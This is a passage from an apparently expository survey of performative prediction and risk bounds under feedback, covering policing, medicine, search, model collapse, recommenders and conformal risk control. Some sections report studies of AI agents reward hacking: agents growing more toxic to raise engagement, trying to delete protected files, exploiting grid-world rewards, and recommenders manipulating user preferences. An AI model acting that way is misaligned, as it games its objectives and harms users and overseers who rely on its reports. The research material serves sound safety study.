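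Reports weaken the feedback but don't remove it as long as officers' own discoveries count at all. The distortion is larger when the areas differ more. If the rates are 10% in A and 20% in the other area, and reports have a weight of 10%, A should get a third of the patrols but gets about 9%.

The proposed correction changes the data that enter the program but not the program itself. The department keeps a smaller share of the incidents that officers discover in areas they visit more often. If the officer goes to B on 80% of days, the department would keep 20% of the discoveries in B and 80% of those in A. The number it keeps from each area is then proportional to the crime rate, because the extra discarding cancels the extra visits. This is a version of the reweighting in off-policy evaluation, and it works because the department knows how likely each patrol was.

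The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate when they visit, and that patrols don't deter it. The evidence for the runaway effect is also simulated. Lum and Isaac (2016), whose work Ensign and colleagues build on, applied the PredPol algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, together with an artificial population of likely drug users based on health surveys. The simulated police kept returning to the same neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac did not observe any department's patrols changing in this way.

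### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses how a medical model can cause harm while remaining accurate, even when every outcome is recorded. Police software, by contrast, can go wrong because its data cover too little of the crime.

Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to every patient with a certain cancer. Half have slow-growing tumours, and 80% of them survive for a year. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive. Without radiotherapy, only 20% of the second group would survive. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a worse outcome for fast-growing tumours. Doctors then stop giving these patients radiotherapy, because it is burdensome and seems to do little for them, and their survival rate falls to 20%.

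Hospitals often judge such a model by its discrimination, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. In this example, discrimination rises from 0.71 before deployment to 0.80 afterwards, but 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die. A committee that used discrimination as its safety measure would conclude that the model had improved.

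A calibration check would reveal the change at first, since the model predicts 40% survival and only 20% of patients survive. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will predict 20% and be calibrated again. The doctors will see an even stronger reason to withhold treatment, so the model is performatively stable and the harm continues.

Good calibration both before and after deployment does not show that a model is useful, because it means that patients with a given prediction survive as often as they did before doctors used the model. A model that leads to better treatment will look miscalibrated, because more patients will survive than it predicted. To tell benefit from harm, a hospital has to compare outcomes with those of similar patients whose doctors didn't use the model.

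### When outcomes barely respond

Some institutions want their predictions to change the outcome. Wisconsin's public schools, for example, use a system to predict which pupils are at risk of not graduating so that they can help them. Farina and Perdomo treated the jump in graduation rates at the system's cutoff as evidence of an abrupt reaction to the predictions. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in the main evaluation of the system, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). From nearly ten years of records, they found that the system ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not reliably rule out that it had no positive effect.

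A prediction changes an outcome only if someone acts on it and the action works. If a school flags a tenth of its pupils and its help raises their chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, the overall graduation rate rises by only half a point. A bound on the overall dropout rate would hardly change, however the school's response changes at the cutoff. So a system can be widely used and influence official decisions but still produce little feedback.

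### Search rankings and clicks

A search engine affects behaviour more directly, because users can click only on what they see. *An Engine Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect on real users. Volunteers installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results at random, without telling them when. Because arrangements were assigned at random, differences in clicks between them were caused by the arrangement and not by the quality of the pages.

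In an experiment covering tens of thousands of clicks, placing a search result lower substantially reduced the clicks it received. This is some of the strongest evidence of feedback in a deployed system because users' reactions were measured rather than assumed. However, the experiment covered only one round of the feedback loop. It did not track how the search engine would normally learn from those clicks and rearrange its results again.

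Hardt analyses the later rounds in theory. In his example, clicks depend 90% on the platform's own ranking and 10% on the quality of the item. He assumes that the platform rescales its scores to a fixed overall size after each retraining, so that only their relative values matter, and that a score has the same proportional effect on every item. A measure of the gap between the scores and true quality then shrinks by at least 10% per round. The ranking eventually matches quality, although the scores themselves are not accurate, as with the penalty on watch-time predictions.

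### Language models trained on their own output

Developers train language models on web text, which increasingly includes text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, warned that repeated training on generated text could lead to "model collapse", in which later models lose much of the variety of human writing.

One cause is sampling. Suppose a model generates a certain phrase in one of every 10,000 sentences on average, and a developer trains the next model only on 10,000 sentences from the first. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, if the next model only reproduces its training data, it will never generate the phrase, and neither will any later model in the series.

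Other researchers, including Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), answered that this describes an unrealistic procedure, because developers keep their old data and continue to add human text. Hardt's analysis supports their side. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of the next word in human text, $P_t$ the distribution that the model has learned by round $t$, and $\lambda$ the share of generated text in each new training set. Then

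$$
P_t-P^*=\lambda^t\,(P_0-P^*).
$$

When 90% of the training text is generated, 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds and about 1% after 44. The human text also keeps phrases from disappearing, since a phrase's frequency in the training distribution is always at least a tenth of its frequency in human writing. If all the text is generated, $\lambda$ is 1 and the error stays the same.

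Keeping all earlier data makes the process stable but slow. Hardt shows that if each round adds nine generated texts for every human one to a growing pool, the error eventually shrinks like $t^{-0.1}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. Halving the error then takes about a thousand times as many rounds, which would be too slow to help a developer who retrains a few times a year.

The formula assumes that each model learns the distribution of its training data exactly, so it leaves out the sampling losses that drive collapse. It also assumes that the human part of the data comes from $P^*$, the distribution the developer cares about. The amount of generated text in real training sets has to be measured separately.

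Generated text affects risk bounds even if no model collapses. Suppose a model's distribution of next words differs from that of human writers by a total variation distance of 0.10, and the developer tests it on text of which 90% came from the same model. The measured distance will be only 0.01, even though the model hasn't improved, because its own output has replaced most of the human text that would reveal its errors.

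### Institutions that change their rules

Generated text can also lead people to change how an institution works. Curl is a free program that a great many devices use to transfer data over the internet. In January 2026, its maintainers announced that they would stop paying people who reported security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, blamed a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI.

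Suppose a developer had built an agent that searches for security flaws and shown, from hundreds of past submissions, that at least 15% of its reports earn a reward. The share earning a reward would have dropped to zero when the payments stopped, even if the reports were as good as before. People who found flaws without AI lost their rewards too.

This is a single observed change, and there is no comparable project without AI-written reports to show what would have happened otherwise. It also arose from the combined volume of submissions, so a developer who tried one agent on the project beforehand would probably have seen no reaction, like the engineers with 100 walkers on the bridge.

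## Agents with an incentive to shift the distribution

The people who sent curl worthless reports gained nothing when curl stopped paying for them, so that change was a side effect. Other shifts help the system that causes them. Suppose a developer judges a news recommender by how accurately it predicts which articles users will click. The recommender can score better by learning users' tastes or by making those tastes easier to predict. If changing tastes works, training will tend to favour recommenders that do it, whether or not the developer wants that.

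### Side effects and selected shifts

Researchers separate the two cases with a graph whose arrows run from causes to their effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a quantity if controlling that quantity, separately from everything else the agent affects, would change its score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this idea to intention. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its score.

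The customer-support agent's apologies and small credits discourage complaints. If the developer scores the agent only on how quickly conversations end, the drop in complaints is a side effect. If every complaint lowers the score, training favours any policy that discourages complaints, including policies that nobody thought to test.

### The worst policy an optimiser could return

Suppose a developer has shown that $R(\pi_0,\pi_0)\le\delta$, so the present policy $\pi_0$ fails with probability at most $\delta$ in the environment that has adapted to it. An optimiser then searches a set $\Pi$ of policies and returns the one with the highest score, $\hat\pi$. The old bound does not limit $R(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)$, because the policy and the environment have both changed. To cover whatever the optimiser returns, the developer needs

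$$
\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}R(\pi,\pi)\le\delta .
$$

If every policy in $\Pi$ has a risk of at most $\delta$, then so does $\hat\pi$, because it belongs to $\Pi$. This condition is also necessary if the developer knows nothing about how the score relates to failure, because the optimiser would return a policy with a risk above $\delta$ if that policy scored highest.

Suppose the delivery robot always drives slowly now, and the only alternative is always driving fast. If an analyst uses the present table for both policies, the worst-case probability of a fall within three steps is 1.5%. If she evaluates each policy in the environment it causes, including the pallets, the worst case is 4.5%. The two methods agree only if the environment is the same for every policy, which *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* treats as a special case.

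An engineer can find the 1.5% with the backward calculation by assuming the riskiest action in each state instead of the policy's own action. This doesn't work for the 4.5%, because under $K_\pi$ the probabilities of the next state depend on the whole policy, including the actions she has not yet chosen.

Selecting policies by score can make a rare dangerous policy certain to be chosen. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 candidate policies have a risk of 0.1%, and the other one shifts its environment and has a risk of 20%. A developer who picked at random would face an average risk of about 0.12%. If the shift also gives the dangerous policy the best score, an optimiser will pick it every time, and the risk will be 20%.

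Testing all 1,000 policies takes few extra trials per policy. With 3,000 clean trials each, the 95% upper limit is 0.1% for a single policy, or about 0.33% for each policy if the limits must hold for all 1,000 at once. But each policy must run until people have reacted to it, so the developer needs 1,000 deployments, which would take twenty years at fifty releases a year.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

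In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They don't consider all such shifts harmful. A good collision warning, for example, makes drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. They are concerned about learners that improve their scores by causing a shift when the designer wanted them to improve in some other way.

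A learner has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise its performance. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learner would not learn the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. For instance, a recommender that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for making users easier to predict next month. The incentive still exists, and a change in the training method can lead the learner to act on it.

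They built two small environments, which they call unit tests, to detect this. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be 0 in the next round. When both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second raises its error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first from the next round onwards. A learner that considers only the current round has no reason to accept the extra 0.25.

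The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives ½ more reward in the current round, but an agent that always defects gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The choice between A and B in Bell and colleagues' toy problem has the same structure. They wanted the agent to defect because they had set it to maximise only its current reward, so an agent that cooperates has found the incentive they meant to keep hidden.

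Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning (where one procedure adjusts another learning algorithm). Many learners train in parallel, and after each interval the procedure replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The learners still optimised only their current reward or loss, but with large populations and short intervals they often failed the tests.

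The table suggests why. An agent that switches to defecting earns ½ for one round and −½ in every later round, while steady cooperators earn 0. Unless the comparison falls in that first round, the defector scores lower and the procedure tends to replace it. The copying step therefore favors agents whose actions have better long-term effects, even though each learner ignores those effects.

Krueger and colleagues found a second mechanism, which doesn't need a longer time horizon. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly receives −½ when it defects, because it also defected the round before, and 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the round before. This makes cooperation look better than it is in any single round. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without any meta-learning, but only when the researchers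 started it in a particular way.

Adding population-based training changes which policies the search tends to return, even though the loss and the environment stay the same, so a developer's earlier risk figure may no longer apply.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of any shift it causes goes to another learner. This brought undesired behaviour in the unit tests close to the level of ordinary learning, although with ten learners and the shortest interval, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

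Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift in users' interests in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users whose interests matched the top article came back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Above an accuracy of about 60%, the recommenders it trained caused more shift than ordinary ones with the same accuracy, and below that level they caused less. The researchers think context swapping failed because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendation in one copy may be a poor one in another.

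The simulation's rules guarantee that recommendations change users, so the experiment shows only that the training method affects how much they change. Context swapping also assumes that the copies of the environment don't influence each other. A developer could rotate recommenders between groups of real users, but people in different groups talk to each other. A warehouse has only one staff, so it doesn't provide separate copies to rotate agents between.

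### Language models that adapt during a run

A language-model agent can change its behaviour without any training, because each action depends on the preceding text. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that feedback during use can change a model's outputs while its parameters stay fixed. The agent still has a single policy, a rule that maps histories to actions. Testing it only in short conversations reveals little about how it acts after a long history of feedback.

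*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies in-context reward hacking, a term from a 2024 paper by Pan and colleagues. It occurs when an agent gets better at its stated task over repeated interactions while becoming less safe. According to *LCO*, a GPT-4 agent in the earlier work wrote more toxic tweets as it tried to increase engagement, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

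Wan and colleagues ran two tests on four models. In one, an agent rewrote tweets over several rounds to increase engagement, and they counted the runs in which toxicity tended to rise. In the other, agents used simulated tools, and GPT-4 judged how often they behaved unsafely. Their remedy, LCO, has the model write three to five safety rules before it starts. The model then generates several candidate actions, combines and rewrites them, and selects one that is safe and effective.

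| Model | Runs with rising toxicity | With LCO | Rate of unsafe tool use | With LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 46% | 32% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 37% | 22% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 43% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 53% | 33% | 6% |

If toxicity had no trend, it would rise in about half of the runs, so the effect on GPT-3.5's tweets is small and the other three effects are clear. Simply instructing the model to put safety before the task limited toxicity better than LCO did on GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-3.5 scored the tweets' engagement in place of human readers, so the experiments show agents drifting in response to feedback, but not changing an audience's tastes.

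In deployment the two effects could combine. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term environmental co-adaptation for loops in which an agent's actions alter its later inputs, giving it repeated chances to exploit a small flaw in its instructions. Drift can also happen when the agent cannot change its environment. *COBALT* (2026) gives coding models feedback from faulty tests that they cannot edit. Even recent models often changed their code to fit the wrong feedback. Drift alone therefore does not establish that an agent has changed its environment.

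Evidence on newer models mostly concerns flawed rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid worlds from 2017 into text and tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B. The models received an observed reward, while a hidden reward measured what the designer wanted. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini collected points by stepping on and off one arrow tile instead of going round the track. In a tomato-watering task, it earned 13.3 observed points but only 3.4 hidden ones, which Çağatan and Zhao consider consistent with exploiting the channel through which the agent sees the tomatoes. When they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap between the two rewards grew.

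The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored well on a test of whether agents accept being switched off because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it. A good score can therefore mean that a model has not understood how to gain from bad behaviour, and a more capable model might work it out. One of the grid worlds, Friend and Foe, does adapt to the policy. A simulated friend or foe estimates the agent's policy from its past choices and places the reward accordingly. The models did well there, but the observed reward in that task is also what the designer wants, so their scores don't show whether they would shift an environment against the designer's wishes.

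### Controllers that break their own assumptions

A similar problem arises in formal verification. In reactive synthesis, an engineer specifies an assumption $A$ about the environment and a guarantee $G$ that the system must provide, and a program constructs a controller that satisfies "if $A$, then $G$". This statement is true whenever $A$ is false, so a controller can meet the specification by making $A$ false instead of providing $G$.

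Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with a maze of two rows and three columns. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the middle column is the only way between the rows. A robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. A second robot, which the first treats as a moving obstacle, must keep returning to the other two corners. The assumption is that the second robot does so, and therefore always eventually leaves the middle column.

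An existing synthesis tool produced a controller that waits for the second robot to go up, moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can never return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the controller is formally correct, even though the first robot never visits the upper left corner.

A similar loophole exists for risk bounds. Let $A$ be the event that staff keep the warehouse corridor clear, and suppose the engineer has proved $P(F\cap A)\le1\%$, where $F$ is a fall. Then

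$$
P(F)\le P(F\cap A)+P(\text{not }A)\le 1\%+P(\text{not }A).
$$

Suppose an optimiser only has to keep $P(F\cap A)$ below 1%, where $A$ is the event that the corridor is clear. If the corridor is clear 99% of the time, the total risk is at most 2%. If a new policy leads staff to leave pallets there half the time, the bound rises to 51%. The optimiser can satisfy its constraint by making clear corridors rare.

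Majumdar and colleagues fix the maze example by requiring the controller to be non-conflicting, which means that at every point in every possible run, the environment must still have some way to fulfil its assumption. The controller that parks in the corner breaks this rule as soon as it stops there for good. In the new solution, the first robot waits until the second has reached the upper right corner, crosses to its goal, and later gives way again on the way back.

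An engineer cannot just add this rule to $G$, because whether a run satisfies $G$ depends on that run alone, while the new rule concerns other ways the run could have continued. The researchers therefore changed the algorithm, which now has four nested loops instead of three. In the usual implementation, which handles sets of states together, the number of steps still grows at most with the square of the number of states. In the original mazes, the new algorithm was about ten times slower. For a maze with 20 rows, it took 201 seconds instead of 21, and the controller had 5,799 internal states instead of 64. Much of the difference in size arises because the small controller only blocks the other robot. When the researchers changed the maze to make blocking impossible, the old controller had 3,926 states and the new one had 6,000.

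The repair assumes that the environment can use any opening the controller leaves. If the second robot had to recharge in the lower left corner before going to the upper right, the controller might still block it. The rule also requires only that $A$ remain possible. A warehouse robot that lets staff clear the corridor but discourages them from doing so can be non-conflicting even if $P(A)$ is small, so a risk bound needs a lower limit on $P(A)$ under the new policy.

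Some assumptions are false from the start. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) assumed that turning the forklift would clear its distance sensor. In the corner of a real room, the forklift turned, faced another wall and stopped. The controller had not made the assumption false, so a non-conflicting controller would not have helped, and the specification needed a more accurate assumption.

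### Removing the incentive

Another approach is to train the agent so that a shift brings it no reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this to "delicate state", parts of the environment that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as users' political beliefs. The method scores each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would under a default action.

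Suppose a recommender shows one article in each of two rounds. A useful article always gets 6 clicks. A sensational one gets 5 at first, but it changes users' interests so that a second sensational article gets 10. Two sensational articles get 15 clicks and two useful ones get 12, so ordinary training favours the sensational articles. The path-specific score leaves out the change in interests and counts 5 + 5 = 10 for the sensational articles, so the recommender chooses the useful ones. Leaving out this change removes the arrows from the action to users' interests in the causal graph.

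The useful articles may also change what users like, and the score doesn't count that change either. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can have systematic side effects, and they consider it safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives rough handling. Nobody has a general method for proving that a state is stable. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to seek a harmful shift, but the developer still has to measure $R(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)$.

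She also needs to know what users' interests would have been under the default action. Experiments alone cannot identify these path-specific effects, except over a single step, so she needs a causal model of how users respond.

A penalty can instead target the shift itself. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses a learned model of users to estimate, before deployment, how a recommender would change their preferences. The developer defines which shifts count as safe, for example those that stay close to users' initial preferences, and training penalises the rest. In simulations, the penalised recommenders caused shifts that were significantly closer to the safe ones. Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty also discourages side effects, but only if the model correctly predicts them for policies that have not been deployed.

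### Deciding which influence is legitimate

Both remedies require the designer to choose a baseline. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that this choice is a value judgement that mathematics cannot settle. In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them at first but comes to like them. By his preferences at the time, the first showing is worth −100 and each later one +100. Over ten rounds, a system that adds up these values gets +800 for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and 0 for leaving him alone.

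Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he already believes conspiracy theories when the system starts, the system will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, including the person's initial preferences and those at each moment. They find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many situations the only acceptable action is to do nothing. Adding Bob's beliefs to the state makes the transition kernel independent of the policy, but it does not settle whether his earlier or later preferences should be used to judge the result. The same numbers could also describe an influence that most people would welcome.

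Farquhar and colleagues have a partial answer, since their designer only has to choose a default action and decide what the agent may not use as a means, without ranking beliefs or saying which ones users ought to hold. Krueger and colleagues likewise distinguish removing an incentive to change people's preferences from creating an incentive to preserve them, because people may change their minds for good reasons.

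The objection matters less when the definition of failure doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A robot falling down the stairs is a failure even if the warehouse staff have changed their opinion of the robot. For a recommender that changes what its users want, the failure set $F$ may depend on whether harm is judged by the users' earlier or later preferences. The system could then meet a 1% limit under one definition and exceed it under the other.

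## Recalibrating and monitoring a bound after deployment

A developer who cannot predict how people will react to a system can start cautiously, measure the risk once they have reacted, and relax the system's limits in small steps. *Performative Risk Control* turns this into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. In its example, a lender automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is at most $1-\lambda$ and sends the rest to a human reviewer. A higher $\lambda$ makes the lender more cautious, and at $\lambda=1$ it approves almost nobody automatically.

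The loss is 1 if the system approves someone who then falls seriously behind on payments, and 0 otherwise. $R(\lambda,\lambda')$ is the average loss that threshold $\lambda'$ would have on the people who apply while $\lambda$ is in force. The lender wants to keep $R(\lambda,\lambda)$, the risk after applicants have adjusted to $\lambda$, at or below a limit $\alpha$.

### Loosening a threshold in steps

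The lender starts at a threshold known to cause no loss and collects $n$ cases under it. It can then calculate the loss $\hat R$ that any lower threshold would have had on those cases. The next threshold $\lambda_t$ is the lowest $\lambda$ for which

$$
\hat R(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda)+c+\tau(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda)\le\alpha .
$$

The confidence width $c$ allows for sampling error, and the penalty $\tau$ times the size of the step allows for people's reaction to the new threshold. The lender deploys $\lambda_t$, collects new cases and repeats the calculation. It stops when a step is shorter than a preset minimum.

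Suppose $\alpha=0.3$, $\tau=1.5$ and each round has 2,000 cases. With at most 250 rounds and 90% confidence in all of them together, a normal approximation gives $c\approx0.035$. The lender starts with a threshold of $\lambda=1$. If a threshold of 0.84 would have had a loss of 0.025 on the first 2,000 applicants, the sum is 0.025 + 0.035 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.30. This equals $\alpha$, so the lender can lower the threshold to 0.84 but no further.

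Applicants then adjust, and in the next 2,000 cases the loss is 0.06 at a threshold of 0.84, instead of 0.025, and 0.13 at a threshold of 0.75. Since 0.13 + 0.035 + 1.5 × 0.09 = 0.30, the lender moves to 0.75. The steps usually get shorter as the measured loss approaches the limit, and with these numbers the lender stops when a step is below about 0.004.

The penalty works because of an assumption about sensitivity. For any fixed threshold used to judge the cases, moving the deployed threshold by one unit changes the distribution of losses by at most $\gamma$ in Wasserstein distance, so it changes the average loss by at most $\gamma$ too. (In this section $\gamma$ is neither a discount factor nor a convexity constant.) If the confidence bounds hold, a step of size $s$ gives

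$$
R(\lambda_t,\lambda_t)\le R(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda_t)+\gamma s\le\alpha-(\tau-\gamma)s .
$$

The risk therefore stays within the limit if $\tau$ is at least $\gamma$. Setting $\tau$ above $\gamma$ leaves a safety margin, which is useful because nobody knows $\gamma$ exactly. If $\tau$ were 1 and $\gamma$ were 1.38, a step of 0.2 could raise the risk to 0.376.

The theorem gives three guarantees, which hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. First, at every new threshold, the risk is within the limit $\alpha$ while applicants still behave as they did under the previous threshold. Second, the risk is still within the limit after they adjust to the new one. Third, the risk at the last threshold is at least $\alpha-\Delta\alpha$, where $\Delta\alpha$ is a precision the lender sets in advance, so the procedure doesn't stop at a needlessly strict threshold. In the example, $\Delta\alpha$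 is 0.082, and the final risk lies between 0.218 and 0.3. If the lender sets $\Delta\alpha$ smaller than the data can support, the procedure returns the starting threshold.

### The credit experiments

The researchers tested the procedure on public credit records. In their simulation, applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever this was enough to get them approved, but their chance of default stayed the same. Moving the threshold slightly then affects only applicants in a narrow band of predicted risk. The researchers used the share of defaulters in the data and their greatest concentration in any band to calculate that $\gamma$ was at most 1.38.

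The experiments used $\alpha=0.3$, $n=2{,}000$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\Delta\alpha=0.082$, with 1,000 runs on different random splits of the data. With $\tau=1$ or $\tau=2$, the final risk was almost never outside the intended range, although the theorem allows this in up to 10% of runs. Some values of $\tau$ well below 1.38 also kept the final risk under the limit. The ceiling on $\gamma$ describes the strongest possible reaction anywhere in the range, and the actual reactions were usually weaker. A larger $\tau$ led to smaller steps and more rounds.

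An average can hide rare large losses, so a second version of the procedure limits the average of the worst 10% of losses. The test used records in which only 6.4% of people defaulted, and assigned each default a random loss between 0 and 1. If the lender approved everyone, the average loss would be only 3.2%, but the average over the worst 10% of cases, which include all the defaults, would be 32%. The chosen limit of 25% therefore restricts the lender.

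Because the average over a tenth of the cases can change ten times as fast as the overall average, $\tau$ must be at least $10\gamma$, or 2.05 here. Each round needed 10,000 cases because most cases had no loss and carried little information. In the reported runs, which used $\tau=2$, the final risk always fell within the guaranteed range, but that range was wide, from 0.13 to 0.25.

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the applicants' reaction themselves, so the results show that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real applicants satisfy them.

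### What the procedure needs

The starting threshold must be safe no matter how people react. For example, a lender can start by sending every application to a reviewer, and a robot can start parked. A company that has already dismissed its reviewers may no longer have a safe starting point.

The lender also needs a ceiling on $\gamma$ for the whole range of thresholds before it takes the first step. The researchers suggest using domain knowledge to set it. Early rounds show only how people reacted to the thresholds already tried, and people may react more strongly to lower ones.

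The lender must wait until people have finished adjusting before it collects new cases. Suppose they complete 40% of the remaining change each week, like the warehouse staff, and the lender measures the loss one week after the step from 1 to 0.84. The full reaction could raise the loss by as much as 1.38 × 0.16 = 0.22, and 60% of that, about 0.13, would still be missing from the data. The penalty for the next step covers only the reaction to that step, so the risk could end up about 0.12 above the limit. After eight weeks, less than 2% of the reaction would be missing.

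Finally, a more cautious threshold must never increase the loss. This condition can fail if, for example, a support agent refers so many conversations to human staff that they start making mistakes. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, study what is lost by dropping this condition when the distribution is fixed. If the loss can go up and down, a search through many thresholds may find an unsafe one that looks safe by chance.

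Calibration can fail when a developer chooses among many thresholds with few test cases. Suppose 100 thresholds each have a true risk of 50%, one has no risk, and the limit is 30%. With 20 test cases, each unsafe threshold has about a 2% chance of passing the usual calibration rule. If their losses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%. The rule selects an unsafe threshold whenever one passes, so the expected loss is about 44%. With 100 cases, the chance of selecting an unsafe threshold is below 0.2%. In general, the excess risk grows like $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$ for $m$ thresholds and $n$ cases, so a developer with enough data can search a long list.

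### Reweighting when only the agent's policy changes

Moving in small steps is slow, but sometimes the developer can reuse old data instead. The earlier formula for off-policy evaluation corrected a log for the difference between two known policies, and the same idea works for conformal prediction.

Suppose a robot's calibration data contain 800 pedestrians on quiet streets and 200 on busy ones. The prediction error exceeds 0.8 metres for 2% of the pedestrians on quiet streets and 17% of those on busy ones, or 5% overall. Under a new policy, 20% of encounters will be on quiet streets and 80% on busy ones. To match these proportions, the developer gives each quiet case a weight of 0.25 and each busy case a weight of 4. The weighted share of errors above 0.8 metres is then 14%, so a circle of that radius around the predicted position no longer gives 95% coverage. She widens the circle until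 the weighted share of larger errors, plus a small allowance for the new case itself, is below 5%.

After weighting, the 200 busy cases dominate, so the 1,000 cases are only about as informative as 308 unweighted ones. If the calibration data contained no busy streets, no weights could correct the bound.

The developer may also have used the same data to train the new policy, in which case the calibration cases and the new cases are no longer independent. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. In their example, an engineer trains a model on the measured properties of some proteins and uses it to propose a new one. The engineer is especially likely to pick a protein whose quality the model overestimates.

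The method tries every possible value for the new protein's quality. For each value, it adds the new protein to the data and then leaves out one protein at a time. It weights each omitted protein using the probability that the design algorithm would have proposed it after learning from all the others. The coverage guarantee holds for any prediction model and almost any design algorithm, however abruptly the choice of proteins responds to the data, as long as the order of the data doesn't matter.

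When an agent keeps learning, each new case depends on a longer series of earlier ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) gives a weight for each case under any joint distribution of the data. The weight is the probability that the case occurred last, given the full set of observed cases but not their order.

Suppose the delivery robot drove fast with probability 20% on its first trip and 80% on its second. The record shows one fast trip and one slow one, but not which came first. The order "slow, fast" has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and "fast, slow" has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The probability that the fast trip came second is therefore 0.64/0.68, or 94%. With 20 trips, the exact calculation would sum over more than $10^{18}$ possible orders.

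*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) replaces this calculation with an approximation. The method makes a table of the probability that each past policy gave to each action taken, then rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. The last row contains the weights. For the two trips, the rows and columns already add up to 1, so the approximate answer is 80% instead of 94%. The error is probably much smaller when each policy supplies many cases, and the paper reports small errors in its tests.

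Their procedure uses the weights to estimate the risk of each candidate policy. A search tends to favour policies whose risk is underestimated, so the procedure adds a margin for the largest underestimate among all the candidates. It then deploys one of the policies that still meet the limit, or a safe fallback policy if none does. The guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the number of rounds grows. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses data from a safe policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it. Its guarantee holds for finite samples, but it bounds the average risk instead of the probability that the risk exceeds the limit.

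Guo and colleagues kept the risk below the target in simulated tasks such as cancer diagnosis and stock selection, where the agent learned from the data it collected. They also tested language models on safety questions, but fixed the sequence of models in advance, so those tests did not measure the effects of feedback.

All these methods assume that only the agent's policy changes. Fannjiang and colleagues require the relation between a protein and its quality to stay the same, which is reasonable because nature determines it. Guo and colleagues require each round's situation to come from the same distribution, whatever the agent did before. Such conditions fail if pedestrians learn that a robot always gives way and begin to step out in front of it. If this raises the rate of large errors on busy streets from 17% to 30%, the true miss rate with the old circle is about 24%, while the reweighted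 estimate is still 14%.

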